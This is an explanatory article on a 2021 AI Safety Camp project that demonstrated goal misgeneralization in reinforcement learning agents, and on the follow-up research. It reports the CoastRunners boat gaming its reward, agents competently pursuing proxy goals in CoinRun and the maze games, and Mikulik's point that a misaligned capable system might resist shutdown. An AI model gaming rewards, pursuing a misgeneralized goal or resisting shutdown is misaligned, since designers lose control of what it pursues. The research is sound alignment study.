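# Jack Koch and the AI Safety Camp project on goal misgeneralization

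## The missing demonstration and the team that set out to supply it

Jack Koch is an AI safety researcher who in 2021 co-led a project at AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme that forms research teams from people who want to work on the risks of artificial intelligence. He and his teammates Lauro Langosco, Jacob Pfau, James Le and Lee Sharkey trained agents to play simple video games, altered the games slightly, and found that the agents still played well but headed for the wrong thing. The team called this an objective robustness failure, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in unfamiliar conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. It later renamed the problem "goal misgeneralization", and the work appeared under that name in 2022 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

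Researchers had been describing this failure in theory since at least 2019, using toy mazes and analogies to evolution. As far as the team knew, nobody had yet deliberately produced and demonstrated it in a trained system.

### How the right reward can teach the wrong goal

Reinforcement learning (RL) means training an agent by rewarding the results of its actions. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels on a video game screen, and picks an action, which moves the game to a new state. A reward function R: S × A × S → ℝ, where S is the set of states and A the set of actions, assigns each step a number that can depend on where the agent was, what it did and where it ended up. In a game about collecting a coin, R might be 0 at every step except the one that reaches the coin. Over many millions of steps, the training algorithm adjusts the agent's neural network to make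 behaviour that led to reward more likely.

The networks in the camp project had two outputs, an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. The training algorithm used the critic's estimate to calculate whether an action turned out better or worse than expected.

The reward R shapes the agent's network only during training. Afterwards, the agent acts on what the network computes. An agent that heads for the coin does so because training built coin-seeking into the network. If the coin was always in the same place, the network may have learned to go to that place instead, and the scores would be the same.

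The difference shows only out-of-distribution, in conditions that differ systematically from those of training. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), the preprint that came out of the camp, gives some ordinary examples of such shifts. A robot trained in simulation meets slightly different physics in the real world. A factory controller trained on runs of fixed length is put to work in a plant that runs indefinitely. Engineers usually worry that such a shift will cause a capability generalization failure, in which the agent becomes incompetent and, for example, gets stuck. In goal misgeneralization, the agent remains competent but pursues the wrong goal.

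The intended objective is the reward that the designers trained the agent to obtain. The behavioral objective is the goal the agent appears to pursue, meaning the one that best predicts what it does. A proxy is a goal that correlates with the intended objective in training but may not do so later.

This is different from writing down a bad reward, a problem for which the field already had a famous example. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for getting around the course. The researchers had assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats, and went the wrong way, it scored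 on average 20 percent more than human players.

That boat did what its reward function rewarded. Koch and colleagues distinguish this failure from goal misgeneralization by the agent's score on its own reward function, which is high when the agent games a faulty reward and low when it pursues a misgeneralized goal. They also note that a faulty reward can already cause trouble in training, whereas a wrongly learned goal becomes visible only once conditions change. More testing on the same kind of level will not reveal such a goal, and a better reward function will not necessarily prevent it.

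### The argument before 2021

The camp team's main inspiration was *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which begins with a narrower worry about trained networks that are themselves optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. A training algorithm is an optimizer, because it searches through possible settings of a network. It might find a network that runs its own search, such as a planner. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer. Because nobody writes down a mesa-optimizer's objective, it is whatever happened to produce good performance in training, and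 it may differ from the reward in other situations.

They called the problem of closing that gap inner alignment. They used "outer alignment" for the problem of making the reward match what the programmers want, which was the problem in CoastRunners.

Their toy example is a maze in which every door happens to be red. The reward is

O_base = 1 if the agent reached a door, 0 otherwise.

On the training mazes this is equivalent to

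O_alt = 1 if the agent reached something red, 0 otherwise.

No amount of reward from those mazes can favour one over the other. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a blue door, navigate just as reliably to the red objects, or, according to a footnote, fail to generalize at all.

The same authors gave human evolution as a second example. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness, yet people mostly do not care how common their genes are, and some choose not to have children. The authors called this an evocative analogy that would not survive intense scrutiny, but also, to some extent, an existence proof.

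In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately used theoretical considerations instead of concrete examples to discuss when mesa-optimizers might arise. In the conclusion, they called their work "still only speculative". A machine learning researcher new to the subject could reasonably have asked to see a mesa-optimizer.

Part of the argument does not depend on mesa-optimizers. Vladimir Mikulik isolated that part in *2-D Robustness* (2019), a short note that grew out of the same collaboration. He split robustness, usually treated as a single measure of how well a system keeps working in new conditions, into two axes, one for capabilities and one for alignment. A system whose capabilities fail to generalize breaks, but one whose capabilities generalize while its objective does not will competently do the wrong thing, and might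 even hinder attempts to shut it down if it is capable enough. On this view, more robustness is not always better, since one might prefer a system that gets totally confused to one that competently pursues the wrong objective.

Mikulik admitted that he had no obvious way to measure either axis. In the comments under *2-D Robustness*, a reader questioned whether the axes can be separated at all. If a robot's planner gets stuck, the reader argued, one can always assume the planner is perfect and construct a reward function under which getting stuck was the goal. Another commenter agreed in principle but thought this went too far in practice, because people can often tell incompetence from misdirected effort, for example by running further experiments. That seems right, and it implies that a persuasive demonstration needs an agent whose skill is obvious.

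Two designs for such a demonstration appeared within days of each other in September 2019. Evan Hubinger, first author of the learned-optimization paper, proposed training an agent on small mazes with a green arrow marking the exit, then testing it on larger mazes with the arrow somewhere else. He explained on the podcast AXRP in February 2021 that an agent pursuing the exit and an agent pursuing the arrow would behave identically in training. Which one training produces depends on its inductive biases, meaning its tendency to favour some solutions over others that score equally well. Hubinger guessed that training favours proxies that are simple to specify in terms of the agent's input and easy to pursue.

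He also saw that the experiment could be trivial. If the experimenter makes two rewards identical in training, nobody should be surprised when the agent picks the wrong one. So he wanted an environment natural enough that the proxies were not obviously planted, but simple enough to list the likely proxies and test for each.

Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, had a similar plan but disagreed with Hubinger about whether the agent needed to run an internal search, a point that mattered later. Hubinger thought that without one, the agent would have no objective to get wrong. Shah replied that learned heuristics could generalize just as capably, and that one could infer a goal from the agent's behaviour without looking for a search inside it. He was also less hopeful about the maze. He thought the agent would more likely than not keep its skill if only the arrow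 moved, but he expected it to fail altogether if the maze grew as well. He wanted something far more realistic, such as Minecraft, because he cared about convincing machine learning researchers.

Matthew Barnett proposed a neater design three days after Hubinger's. An agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. It picks up any key it walks over, each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest brings reward. In training, keys are scarce and chests plentiful, so an agent that cares only about keys will still do well, because it keeps running into chests on the way. The experimenter then makes keys plentiful and chests scarce. A key-collector should now gather keys it can never use. Barnett compared this to the human appetite for calories, which made sense when food was scarce. He suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-coded ones, a perfect key-collector and a perfect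 chest-opener, to see which it resembled.

Here the reward and the proxy differ even in training, which partly answers Hubinger's worry about triviality. One commenter welcomed the design but warned that key-hoarding alone would not prove that the agent was a mesa-optimizer. Another asked why that mattered, since the danger comes from capabilities generalizing when the objective does not. Koch and colleagues eventually built versions of both proposals.

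### Koch before the camp

Koch graduated from Yale in May 2019 with a degree in applied mathematics and a concentration in computer science. While there, he did research on natural language processing under Dragomir Radev. He then turned to technical AI safety. In his public writing from 2020, he seems to be sorting out the field's concepts for himself.

In October 2020 Koch published *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, which discusses distinctions from a long research agenda by Andrew Critch and David Krueger. (Krueger would join Koch's project after the first preprint.) One distinction is between safety in general and existential safety. A self-driving car that never crashes is safe, but a world full of such cars could still end in disaster through the combined effects of many AI systems. Another is between alignment, which usually concerns one system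 and one person, and delegation, which extends to many of each. Koch admitted that he had assumed, without examining the idea, that solving alignment would prevent an AI catastrophe. He changed his mind because of Critch's argument.

By the end of December he had also written a long map of alignment research, adapted from a diagram by the researcher Paul Christiano. In one of his few changes, which bears directly on the camp project, he replaced Christiano's "inner alignment" with objective robustness, following a recent clarification by Hubinger. Inner alignment became the special case that applies when the trained model is a mesa-optimizer. He illustrated the change with another maze example, in which a red arrow was at the end of every training maze but at a random spot in every test maze. The question was whether the agent would go to the end or to the arrow. He added that nobody had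 yet been able to demonstrate a mesa-optimizer in modern machine learning.

The camp project studied the broader category on Koch's map, which an experimenter can test from behaviour alone, and did not fill that gap.

### The 2021 camp and its division of labour

The camp that year ran for four months, entirely online. Participants discussed and settled on a concrete research proposal, formed teams, worked in intensive sprints and presented their findings at a final weekend. The hours were modest, judging by the call for the following edition, *Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 Now Open!* (adamShimi, 2021), which lists one hour on a normal workday and seven on a weekend sprint day. One of the six teams studied how a reputation system might stop selfish agents from exhausting a shared resource, and another studied how an agent could learn to ask a mentor for help before doing something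 risky.

Sources differ slightly on who belonged to Koch's team. The camp's report lists three members, Koch, Le and Pfau, with Langosco as an external collaborator. It puts Sharkey on a different team, with Daniel Braun, Joe Kwon and Max Chiswick. That team was trying to understand the inner workings of RL agents by training a simulator of the agent's environment and generating scenes that strongly activate chosen neurons. It tested this method on an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs and jumps towards a coin. The preprint lists Koch, Langosco, Le, Pfau and Sharkey as authors, with Koch and Langosco as equal first contributors.

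The contributions statement in the later conference version is more informative than either list. Koch and Langosco each proposed the project's idea independently. Sharkey suggested using Procgen, a set of procedurally generated video games that includes CoinRun, and conceived the CoinRun test that became the project's best-known result. The camp had assigned him to another team, and he was already working with agents trained on CoinRun. Chiswick, a camp organizer, helped adapt the training code. Shah and Hubinger, who had argued in 2019 over how to run such an experiment, gave guidance and feedback throughout.

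The team sided with Shah in that disagreement. Koch and colleagues count an agent as having a goal if describing it that way helps predict what it does, an approach they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". They do not assume that the agent represents the goal internally. This made the experiment feasible with ordinary agents but left the original question about mesa-optimizers unanswered.

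The team argued that an agent that capably pursues the wrong objective is more dangerous than an incompetent one. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, such as when a car fails to brake, but the damage is limited to those accidents. An agent with the wrong objective can do arbitrarily badly by the true reward, and it becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. The team wanted to produce the first explicit examples of such an agent. It acknowledged that the problem might already seem obvious within the alignment community, and hoped to convince machine learning researchers outside it, especially those who study out-of-distribution robustness and had mostly thought about systems that break. Anyone who watched the CoastRunners boat go round in circles could easily grasp the problem of a faulty reward function, and the team hoped its own agents would make a wrongly learned goal as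 easy to grasp.

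## What the team built and observed in 2021

The team released its preprint in May 2021. On 23 June, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) presented the same experiments on the forum LessWrong, where Koch's username is jbkjr. Koch and Langosco also published a companion post on what to call the failure.

### The common setup

All the games were adaptations of Procgen games, which have too many levels for an agent to do well by memorizing a few routes. Koch and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. Each run took about 30 hours on a single V100 graphics processor. The network had no memory, so it chose each action from the current screen alone.

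The agents learned by Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard RL algorithm that improves an agent in small, cautious steps. After a stretch of play, PPO makes actions with a positive advantage A more likely and those with a negative one less likely, where A is the gap between how an action turned out and what the critic expected. If r is an action's probability after the adjustment divided by its probability before, PPO tries to maximize the average of

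min(r · A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) · A),

where "clip" means that any r below 0.8 counts as 0.8 and any r above 1.2 counts as 1.2. PPO therefore gains nothing by making a good action more than 20 percent likelier in one round of updates, and a single lucky episode cannot transform the agent.

### Three games

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach its reward, a coin at the far right. The team trained an agent on the ordinary game, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. The agent still dodged the hazards competently, but it generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often missed it and continued to the end of the level. Koch and colleagues inferred that the agent's behavioral objective was to reach the far right end, where the coin had always been during training.

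Rohin Shah, who had advised the team, singled out this example in his weekly Alignment Newsletter because it showed particularly clearly that the agent had kept its skill but not its goal. A CoinRun level is hard to cross by luck, so an agent that regularly reaches the far end is plainly still competent.

The cheese maze was a version of Evan Hubinger's 2019 proposal. In Procgen's ordinary maze game, the agent has to find cheese placed at a random spot. The team altered the training mazes so that the cheese was always in the top right corner, then used the ordinary game as the test. In the test, the agent still went to the top right corner and ignored the cheese, so the team inferred that its behavioral objective was to reach that corner. The team moved only the cheese and did not enlarge the mazes, the change that Shah had expected to make the agent fail.

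Koch and colleagues suspected that both agents had learned to go to a place instead of an object because going to a place takes simple actions. In CoinRun, the agent only has to keep moving right. (A fourth experiment removed position as a clue and made the agent choose between colour and shape.) Adam Shimi, who later wrote the call for applications to the next camp, pointed out in a comment on the forum post that getting to the corner of a maze is much more complex than always moving right. He wondered whether the gap in complexity between the proxy and the intended objective affects how many examples it takes to correct the agent. The 2021 experiments did not test that.

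Keys and chests, which Matthew Barnett designed, was different because the proxy was imperfect even in training. The team built it from Heist, another Procgen game. The agent received reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. In a maze with six keys and three chests, it would need only three of the keys. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. Koch and colleagues described its behavioral objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

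Shimi suggested a slightly different reading, that the agent's goal was to collect all the keys and then open all the chests. He asked whether it did open them all when its inventory did not distract it. If so, the failure is mild, because the agent would still get every reward, only later. The training setup discounted rewards by 0.1 percent per step, so a chest opened 100 steps late would be worth about 10 percent less. Barnett's proposed comparison with hand-coded agents might have helped to show which reading was right, but Koch and colleagues relied on watching what the agent did. CoinRun is better evidence, because an agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level loses the reward entirely.

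### When to expect the failure

Koch and colleagues list three conditions that goal misgeneralization plausibly requires. First, training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work when conditions change, because RL agents otherwise tend to memorize simple sequences of actions. Second, some proxy must roughly track the reward during training. Third, that proxy must later diverge from the reward.

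An agent could meet all three conditions and still have learned the intended objective. But varied training and proxies for the objective are hard to avoid, because almost any real-world task requires varied training for the agent to be competent, and complex environments contain many subgoals that usually accompany success. The team concluded that the outcome depends mostly on whether the network's inductive biases lead it to learn a proxy that later fails.

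Following Hubinger's 2019 paper on learned optimization, the team expected agents to favour a proxy that is simpler than the reward, or one that comes up often when the reward is rare. They also expected a proxy to have an advantage if it is easy to predict and the reward is hard to predict without it. In that case, a larger network might be less prone to the failure, because it could model the reward itself. The experiments did not test these hypotheses by varying the size of the network or the rarity of the reward.

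Varied training is both a condition for the failure and the obvious way to prevent it, depending on what varies. CoinRun's 100,000 levels had different platforms and enemies, so the agent learned to handle almost any level. But the coin was always at the same end, so the agent could not learn from these levels whether to pursue the coin or the end of the level.

### Could any agent have known?

If the coin was at the end of every training level, no agent could have known that the coin was the goal, so a sceptic could say the result is unfair to the agent. Hubinger had worried in 2019 that such an experiment would be trivial for this reason.

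Koch and colleagues conceded that the demand might seem unreasonable, but argued that ambiguity about the reward is what makes the problem difficult. More realistic environments are also likely to contain proxies that reliably correlate with the reward until conditions change. The team compared this to inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. Infinitely many reward functions may be consistent with the same behaviour in a fixed environment, and an agent in training faces a similar ambiguity about its own reward.

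The reply is valid as a point about risk, because a designer who overlooks such an ambiguity may get an agent with the wrong goal, even if no agent could have done better. But it does not make the basic CoinRun result surprising. A surprising result would require training levels that showed which goal was intended.

The team trained several CoinRun agents, placing the coin at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of each agent's training levels. In those levels, an agent that ran straight for the end could miss its reward, which gave it some incentive to pursue the coin. The team then tested every agent on levels where the coin was always placed at random. It counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end, and an objective failure when the agent missed the coin but reached the end. Objective failures became rarer as the share of training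 levels with randomly placed coins rose.

Shimi noticed that placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels, or roughly 2,000 of the 100,000, had already cut the failures of objective to about a third. This is encouraging, but some agents still ran past the coin after training on levels from which they could have learned not to. Their behaviour answers the sceptic better than the argument from ambiguity does. Running for the end still worked in at least 98 percent of their training levels, so training put little pressure on them to stop.

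He also noticed that failures of capability became more frequent, and asked the team why. He guessed that a few random coins teach the agent that it should do something more complicated than go right, but not how to do it well. This increase makes the main result a little harder to interpret, because an agent that dies halfway through a level can't go on to run past the coin. Some of the drop in failures of objective may just be due to agents dying first.

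Placing the coin at random as a remedy also requires the designer to know which coincidence to break. The team knew because it had chosen the coincidence. Koch and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments showed the failure exists and illustrated some causes, but did not prove it would happen in problems people care about. To support that claim, they relied on their argument about varied training and common proxies.

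### Looking for the coin inside the network

jbkjr and Langosco tested the published agent from *Understanding RL Vision*, which had been trained on ordinary CoinRun. On levels with the coin moved, it ran past the coin just as theirs did. *Understanding RL Vision* had seemed to contradict this result. It used tools that highlight which parts of the screen raise or lower the critic's estimate of future reward, and the coin appeared to raise it.

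This raised the possibility that the network's critic might assign positive value to the coin even if the coin didn't affect the actor's choices, since the actor chooses actions without using the critic's output. But when jbkjr and Langosco applied the tools to levels where the coin had been moved, the critic generally no longer assigned the coin positive value.

They also looked at the features the network detects. In ordinary levels, one feature seemed to respond to coins. In the altered levels, coins turned up in several features, some of them mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The authors called these results somewhat inconclusive. The network's sensitivity to the coin depended in some way on the coin's surroundings.

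The team got a clearer answer by following the critic's estimate through one episode. It may have risen a little at the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the wall at the far right. They cautiously concluded that both actor and critic had come to favour the proxy. Shimi liked the experiment and asked whether they had tried more than one episode.

Jacob Hilton, who had helped the team with the tools, found a flaw in the comparison. CoinRun has two slightly different versions, the original and the one in Procgen, which lacks some grey squares in the top left of the screen. The published agent had trained on the original, but the team had built its altered levels from the Procgen version. Some of the difference inside the network might therefore have come from the change of version rather than the change in the coin's position.

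Hilton was also concerned that the team had used the altered levels both to select the network's most important features and to measure how much those features mattered to the critic. The network might still have had a coin feature that contributed too little to be selected. He suggested selecting the features on ordinary levels and measuring them on the altered ones.

None of this affected the main finding, and Hilton himself had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level. But the evidence about the network's internals was weaker than Shah suggested in the Alignment Newsletter, where he wrote that the tools had shown both actor and critic paying much more attention to the right wall than to the coin. The clearest evidence about the critic came from a single episode, and the best evidence about the actor was the agent's behavior. The team returned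 to the question for the conference paper.

### What to call it

In their companion post, Koch and Langosco compare two approaches to the problem. The objective-focused approach, from Hubinger and colleagues, focuses on what the trained system is computing. It keeps their division into outer alignment, which requires the training objective to be right in every situation the system will ever meet, and inner alignment, which requires the system's own objective to match the training objective.

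The generalization-focused approach, which comes largely from Shah, focuses on how the system behaves in new conditions, whether or not it contains an objective. Alignment then requires the right behaviour in training and some assurance that the system will not behave catastrophically on any input. On this view, it does not help if the reward function would have correctly scored situations that never came up in training, because those scores had no influence on the system.

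Koch and Langosco found that if the objective-focused approach defines a system's objective purely by its behaviour, any behaviour can look optimal for some objective, even getting stuck. A reader of *2-D Robustness* had raised the same difficulty in 2019. The CoinRun result could itself count as a failure of capability, since the agent never learned the general skill of going after coins. Koch and Langosco thought it more natural to say that the agent had learned to cross levels and was aiming for the wrong thing. They proposed treating failures as a spectrum from incompetence to competent pursuit of the wrong goal, with no sharp boundary.

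Shah strongly preferred the generalization-focused approach. He added in the Alignment Newsletter that his preference was not independent evidence for it, because the post's description drew on his own presentations, comments and conversations with the authors. The approach fits at least the 2021 experiments well, because the team had good evidence of how its agents behaved but very little evidence of what they were computing.

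The team said it had not demonstrated mesa-optimization, because the experiments could not show whether an agent that ran to the end of a level was searching through plans or had learned a large set of reactions to what was on the screen. Many readers associated "inner misalignment" with mesa-optimizers, so Koch and Langosco wrote about objective robustness instead. In a footnote, they acknowledged that the work did demonstrate inner misalignment if the term covers any case where a model's capabilities generalize but its objective does not.

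Others did not always describe the work as cautiously as the team did. In a comment on the forum post, the researcher Neel Nanda had urged the team to put short clips of the agents online, arguing that much of the value of the CoastRunners boat example came from its being funny and easy to share. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, presented the experiments to a wider audience under the title "We Were Right! Real Inner Misalignment". The title is accurate if "inner misalignment" is used broadly, but a viewer who knew the term from Hubinger and colleagues could easily think that someone had finally found a mesa-optimizer.

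One forum commenter objected to the title for a different reason. He considered the maze agents a textbook case of outer misalignment, because the reward alone could not distinguish correct behaviour from incorrect. He seems to have blamed the wrong part of the setup. A reward for reaching the cheese was correct in every maze, including the ones where the agent failed. The training mazes made the cheese and the corner indistinguishable, and the team could have fixed that by moving the cheese, without changing the reward function.

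## From camp preprint to conference paper

The camp preprint of May 2021 went through three more versions, and the author list changed each time. Langosco and Sharkey brought it to an ICML workshop that year under the same title, and the main conference published a heavily revised paper in 2022. The preprint's last revision on arXiv dates from January 2023.

| Version | Name for the failure | Listed authors |
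|---|---|---|
| Preprint, May 2021 | Objective robustness failure | Koch, Langosco, Le, Pfau, Sharkey |
| ICML workshop, 2021 | Objective robustness failure | Langosco, Sharkey |
| ICML paper, 2022 | Goal misgeneralization | Langosco, Koch, Sharkey, Pfau, Krueger |
| arXiv revision, January 2023 | Goal misgeneralization | Langosco, Koch, Sharkey, Pfau, Orseau, Krueger |

David Krueger joined after the first preprint. Koch's 2020 post on terminology had been about the research agenda Krueger wrote with Andrew Critch. According to the paper, Krueger proposed the formal definition and one of the maze experiments, and contributed heavily to the writing. Laurent Orseau's name appears only after the conference. The definition relies on a method that he and two colleagues published in 2018. James Le is an author of the preprint but not of the conference paper.

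Rohin Shah proposed the new name, "goal misgeneralization", which fits his 2021 argument for describing the problem in terms of how a system generalizes. The old name was also slightly misleading, since an agent that runs to the end of every level pursues its objective robustly, even though that objective is the wrong one. A few months later, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) used the term for a wider set of examples in *Goal Misgeneralization*.

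### Agents and devices

In 2021 the team judged goals informally and left a rigorous definition for later, so it could not firmly answer the objection that any behaviour, even getting stuck, is optimal for some reward.

The conference paper's definition compares two explanations of the same behaviour. One treats the trained policy (the rule by which it picks actions) as an agent pursuing some goal. The other treats it as a device, a fixed rule that reacts to whatever is in front of it. For a trajectory τ, the sequence of positions and moves in one episode, the agent explanation gives the probability

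p_agt(τ) = Σ η(R) · p(τ | R),

where the sum runs over a list of possible goals R, η(R) is the weight of each goal before anyone has seen the behaviour, and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent with that goal would produce τ. The device explanation, p_dev, is the same kind of average over devices. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the test environment and p_agt is higher than p_dev for what it does there. If the reward is low and the device explanation is more probable, the policy has failed in capability.

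Averaging over goals weakens that objection, because a contrived reward gets little weight, or none if it is not on the list.

The team applied this to a gridworld of 20 by 20 squares. The possible goals were squares of the grid, all weighted equally. An agent took the best step towards its goal most of the time and a random step otherwise, with the rate of random steps averaged over all values from 0 to 1. A device's only input was the type of square it faced: empty, wall, start or goal.

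One scripted policy imitated the cheese-maze agents by taking the shortest path to a fixed square even when the real goal was somewhere else. Another imitated an incapable policy that had memorized a single route. From an unfamiliar starting point, it moved at random for 50 steps and followed the memorized route only if it happened to cross that route.

Probabilities this small are easier to read as negative logarithms, where a lower number means a more probable trajectory. The misgeneralizing policy scored 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device. With natural logarithms, the gap of 15.9 makes its behaviour about eight million times more probable under the agent explanation. The incapable policy scored 72 as an agent and 69 as a device, so its behaviour is about 20 times more probable under the device explanation.

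The second gap is small because both explanations do about as well as chance. A given sequence of fifty random moves among four directions has a probability of 4⁻⁵⁰, whose negative natural logarithm is 69.3, and the device explanation scores close to that. The agent explanation does nearly as well because its mixture includes agents that move almost entirely at random.

The gridworld is an easy case because the team wrote the trajectories to fit the categories. Anyone applying the definition elsewhere has to choose the goals and devices beforehand, and the classification may depend on that choice. A policy that walked to one dead end and stayed there would be harder to classify than one that wandered, because the dead end is on the list of goals. Both lists also seem hard to draw up for a CoinRun agent, whose input is a screen of pixels. The team had conceded in 2021 that its distinction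 between objective failures and capability failures was new, and that a categorization with a better basis in theory or practice might replace it.

### New tests of the old agents

The CoinRun agent sometimes ran into the coin by accident, so its success rate alone could not show whether the coin affected its behavior at all. The conference paper added a baseline in which the coin was invisible. An agent that ignored coins would collect visible and invisible ones equally often. This agent did not, so it had not wholly ignored the coin. Short retellings tend to omit this detail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which uses the experiment as its example of goal misgeneralization, says the agent "ignored the coin".

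The team also varied the cheese maze by placing the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner during training, instead of always in the corner itself. It trained agents on regions of different sizes, and the larger the region, the more likely the agent was to head for the cheese in the test mazes. Shah and colleagues found something similar when they replicated CoinRun. An agent that trained with coins spread evenly over the last 20 percent of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. The 2021 remedy had instead placed the coin anywhere in the level, but only in a few levels.

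For the conference paper, the team also tested the critic more thoroughly. It repeated the 2021 single-episode comparison with a sample of 950, and the wall at the end of the level still ranked above the coin. The team also mapped which pixels most affected the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out in both training and test levels, and the coin, enemies and buzzsaws occasionally did too. From the maps, the team concluded only that the wall appeared to matter more than the coin, which might still matter somewhat. It found the direction of the effects hard to interpret, since a deadly buzzsaw could seem to raise the estimate.

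The most interesting addition was a wall that the agent could walk through. If the actor had been aiming for the wall, it should have stopped there, but it went through in all 114 trials, even though the critic's value estimates were highest at the wall. The actor seems to have learned to keep moving right, while the critic learned to value being at the wall. In ordinary levels, moving right leads to the wall, so training never brought the two into conflict. Inferring the agent's goal from its critic would therefore have led to the wrong prediction about its behaviour.

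### Colour, shape and the random seed

For its fourth game, the team trained an agent to reach a yellow line that appeared at random spots in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the yellow gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. The training goal was always both yellow and a line, so this counts as goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines.

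Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced the result with the team's own code but found reasons to doubt that such agents prefer colour to shape. The game shrinks its picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In the shrunken picture, lines vanished about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time, so an agent that went to the gem may not have been able to see the line.

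They built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained more than 1,000 agents in it. The new maze cut a training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes on a graphics processor. Most agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many chose a green line over the gem.

A screen makes yellow by combining its red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line by looking at either channel. If it uses green, a green line looks the same as the yellow line it was trained on, and a red line is much harder to find. Which channel it uses appears to be arbitrary. On plain black backgrounds, agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels, split roughly evenly between preferring red lines and preferring green ones. That preference explained just over half the variation in agents' choices between the yellow gem and the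 red line (R² = 0.56), less than Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected.

Of 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, only one remained highly capable while strongly preferring a white gem to a yellow line. This should make people cautious about using a general preference to explain the goal of any one agent, including those in the camp project. Goal misgeneralization is easy to reproduce, but the particular proxy an agent learns may depend on chance.

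Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite preference in their own mazes, where shape generally mattered more than colour. They trained agents on one coloured shape, or on two in succession, and then had them choose between pairs of objects. They used a shallower network and drew red, green and blue in one channel each, so the two results do not really conflict, and neither supports a general rule for RL agents.

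The more useful part of their work is an attempt to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. They gave each feature, such as "red" or "cross", a value, and treated an object's value as the sum of its features' values. In their model, training on a goal raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a set level, with some values rising faster than others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the level is 4 and all features rise at the same rate. Training on a red cross gives red 2 and cross 2. Further training on a red ring starts from a total of 2, the value red already has, so red and ring each gain only 1. The agent ends up with red at 3, cross at 2 and ring at 1. It values rings least, although it learned about them most recently, and it prefers the red cross, with a total of 5, to the red ring it was just trained to reach, with a total of 4.

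Brown and Young saw these patterns in their trained agents. Early goals persisted, features that recurred grew stronger, and strong old features held back new ones. When they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order probably explains only a small part of the differences. Each agent also had just one random seed, which is a weakness given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, though Brown and Young argue that their many similar training histories partly make up for this.

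### Inside the cheese-maze network

The camp team had learned little about what its networks computed. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) investigated this further in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using one of the team's cheese-maze networks, which had been trained with cheese in the 5-by-5 region at the top right.

Mini and colleagues first collected about 5,000 mazes in which the path to the cheese and the path to the corner split at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so it did not simply go to the corner. A simple statistical model using only three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the split, predicted the outcome 82.4 percent of the time. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after allowing for the number of steps needed to reach it. They concluded that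 the network pursued more than one goal, depending on the situation.

About halfway through the network, they found that 11 of 128 channels were active at the location of the cheese. To check that these channels affected behaviour, they replaced the channels' activity with activity from a different maze. The network's preferred move at the split changed 40 percent of the time when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, compared with 11 percent when it was in the same place.

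They could often send the agent to a spot they had chosen by raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at that point in the network. This worked less well far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any of their edits, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that they had not found.

This changes the explanation of the failure, because the agent did represent where the cheese was. It sometimes acted on that and sometimes went to the corner anyway. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a forum post on the same network, traces the problem to the last convolutional layer, where many channels correspond to a direction such as "up" or "right". When the cheese is in the training region, these channels point to it. When it is elsewhere, they often point to the top right. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose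 a target*, a later post, extends the work to mazes with several targets.

A channel that marks the cheese represents something the agent can pursue, but Mini and colleagues did not show that the network searches through plans for reaching the cheese, which it would have to do to be a mesa-optimizer.

### Attempts to prevent the failure

Later researchers have used the team's games to look for remedies that need less foresight from the designer than moving the coin or the cheese during training.

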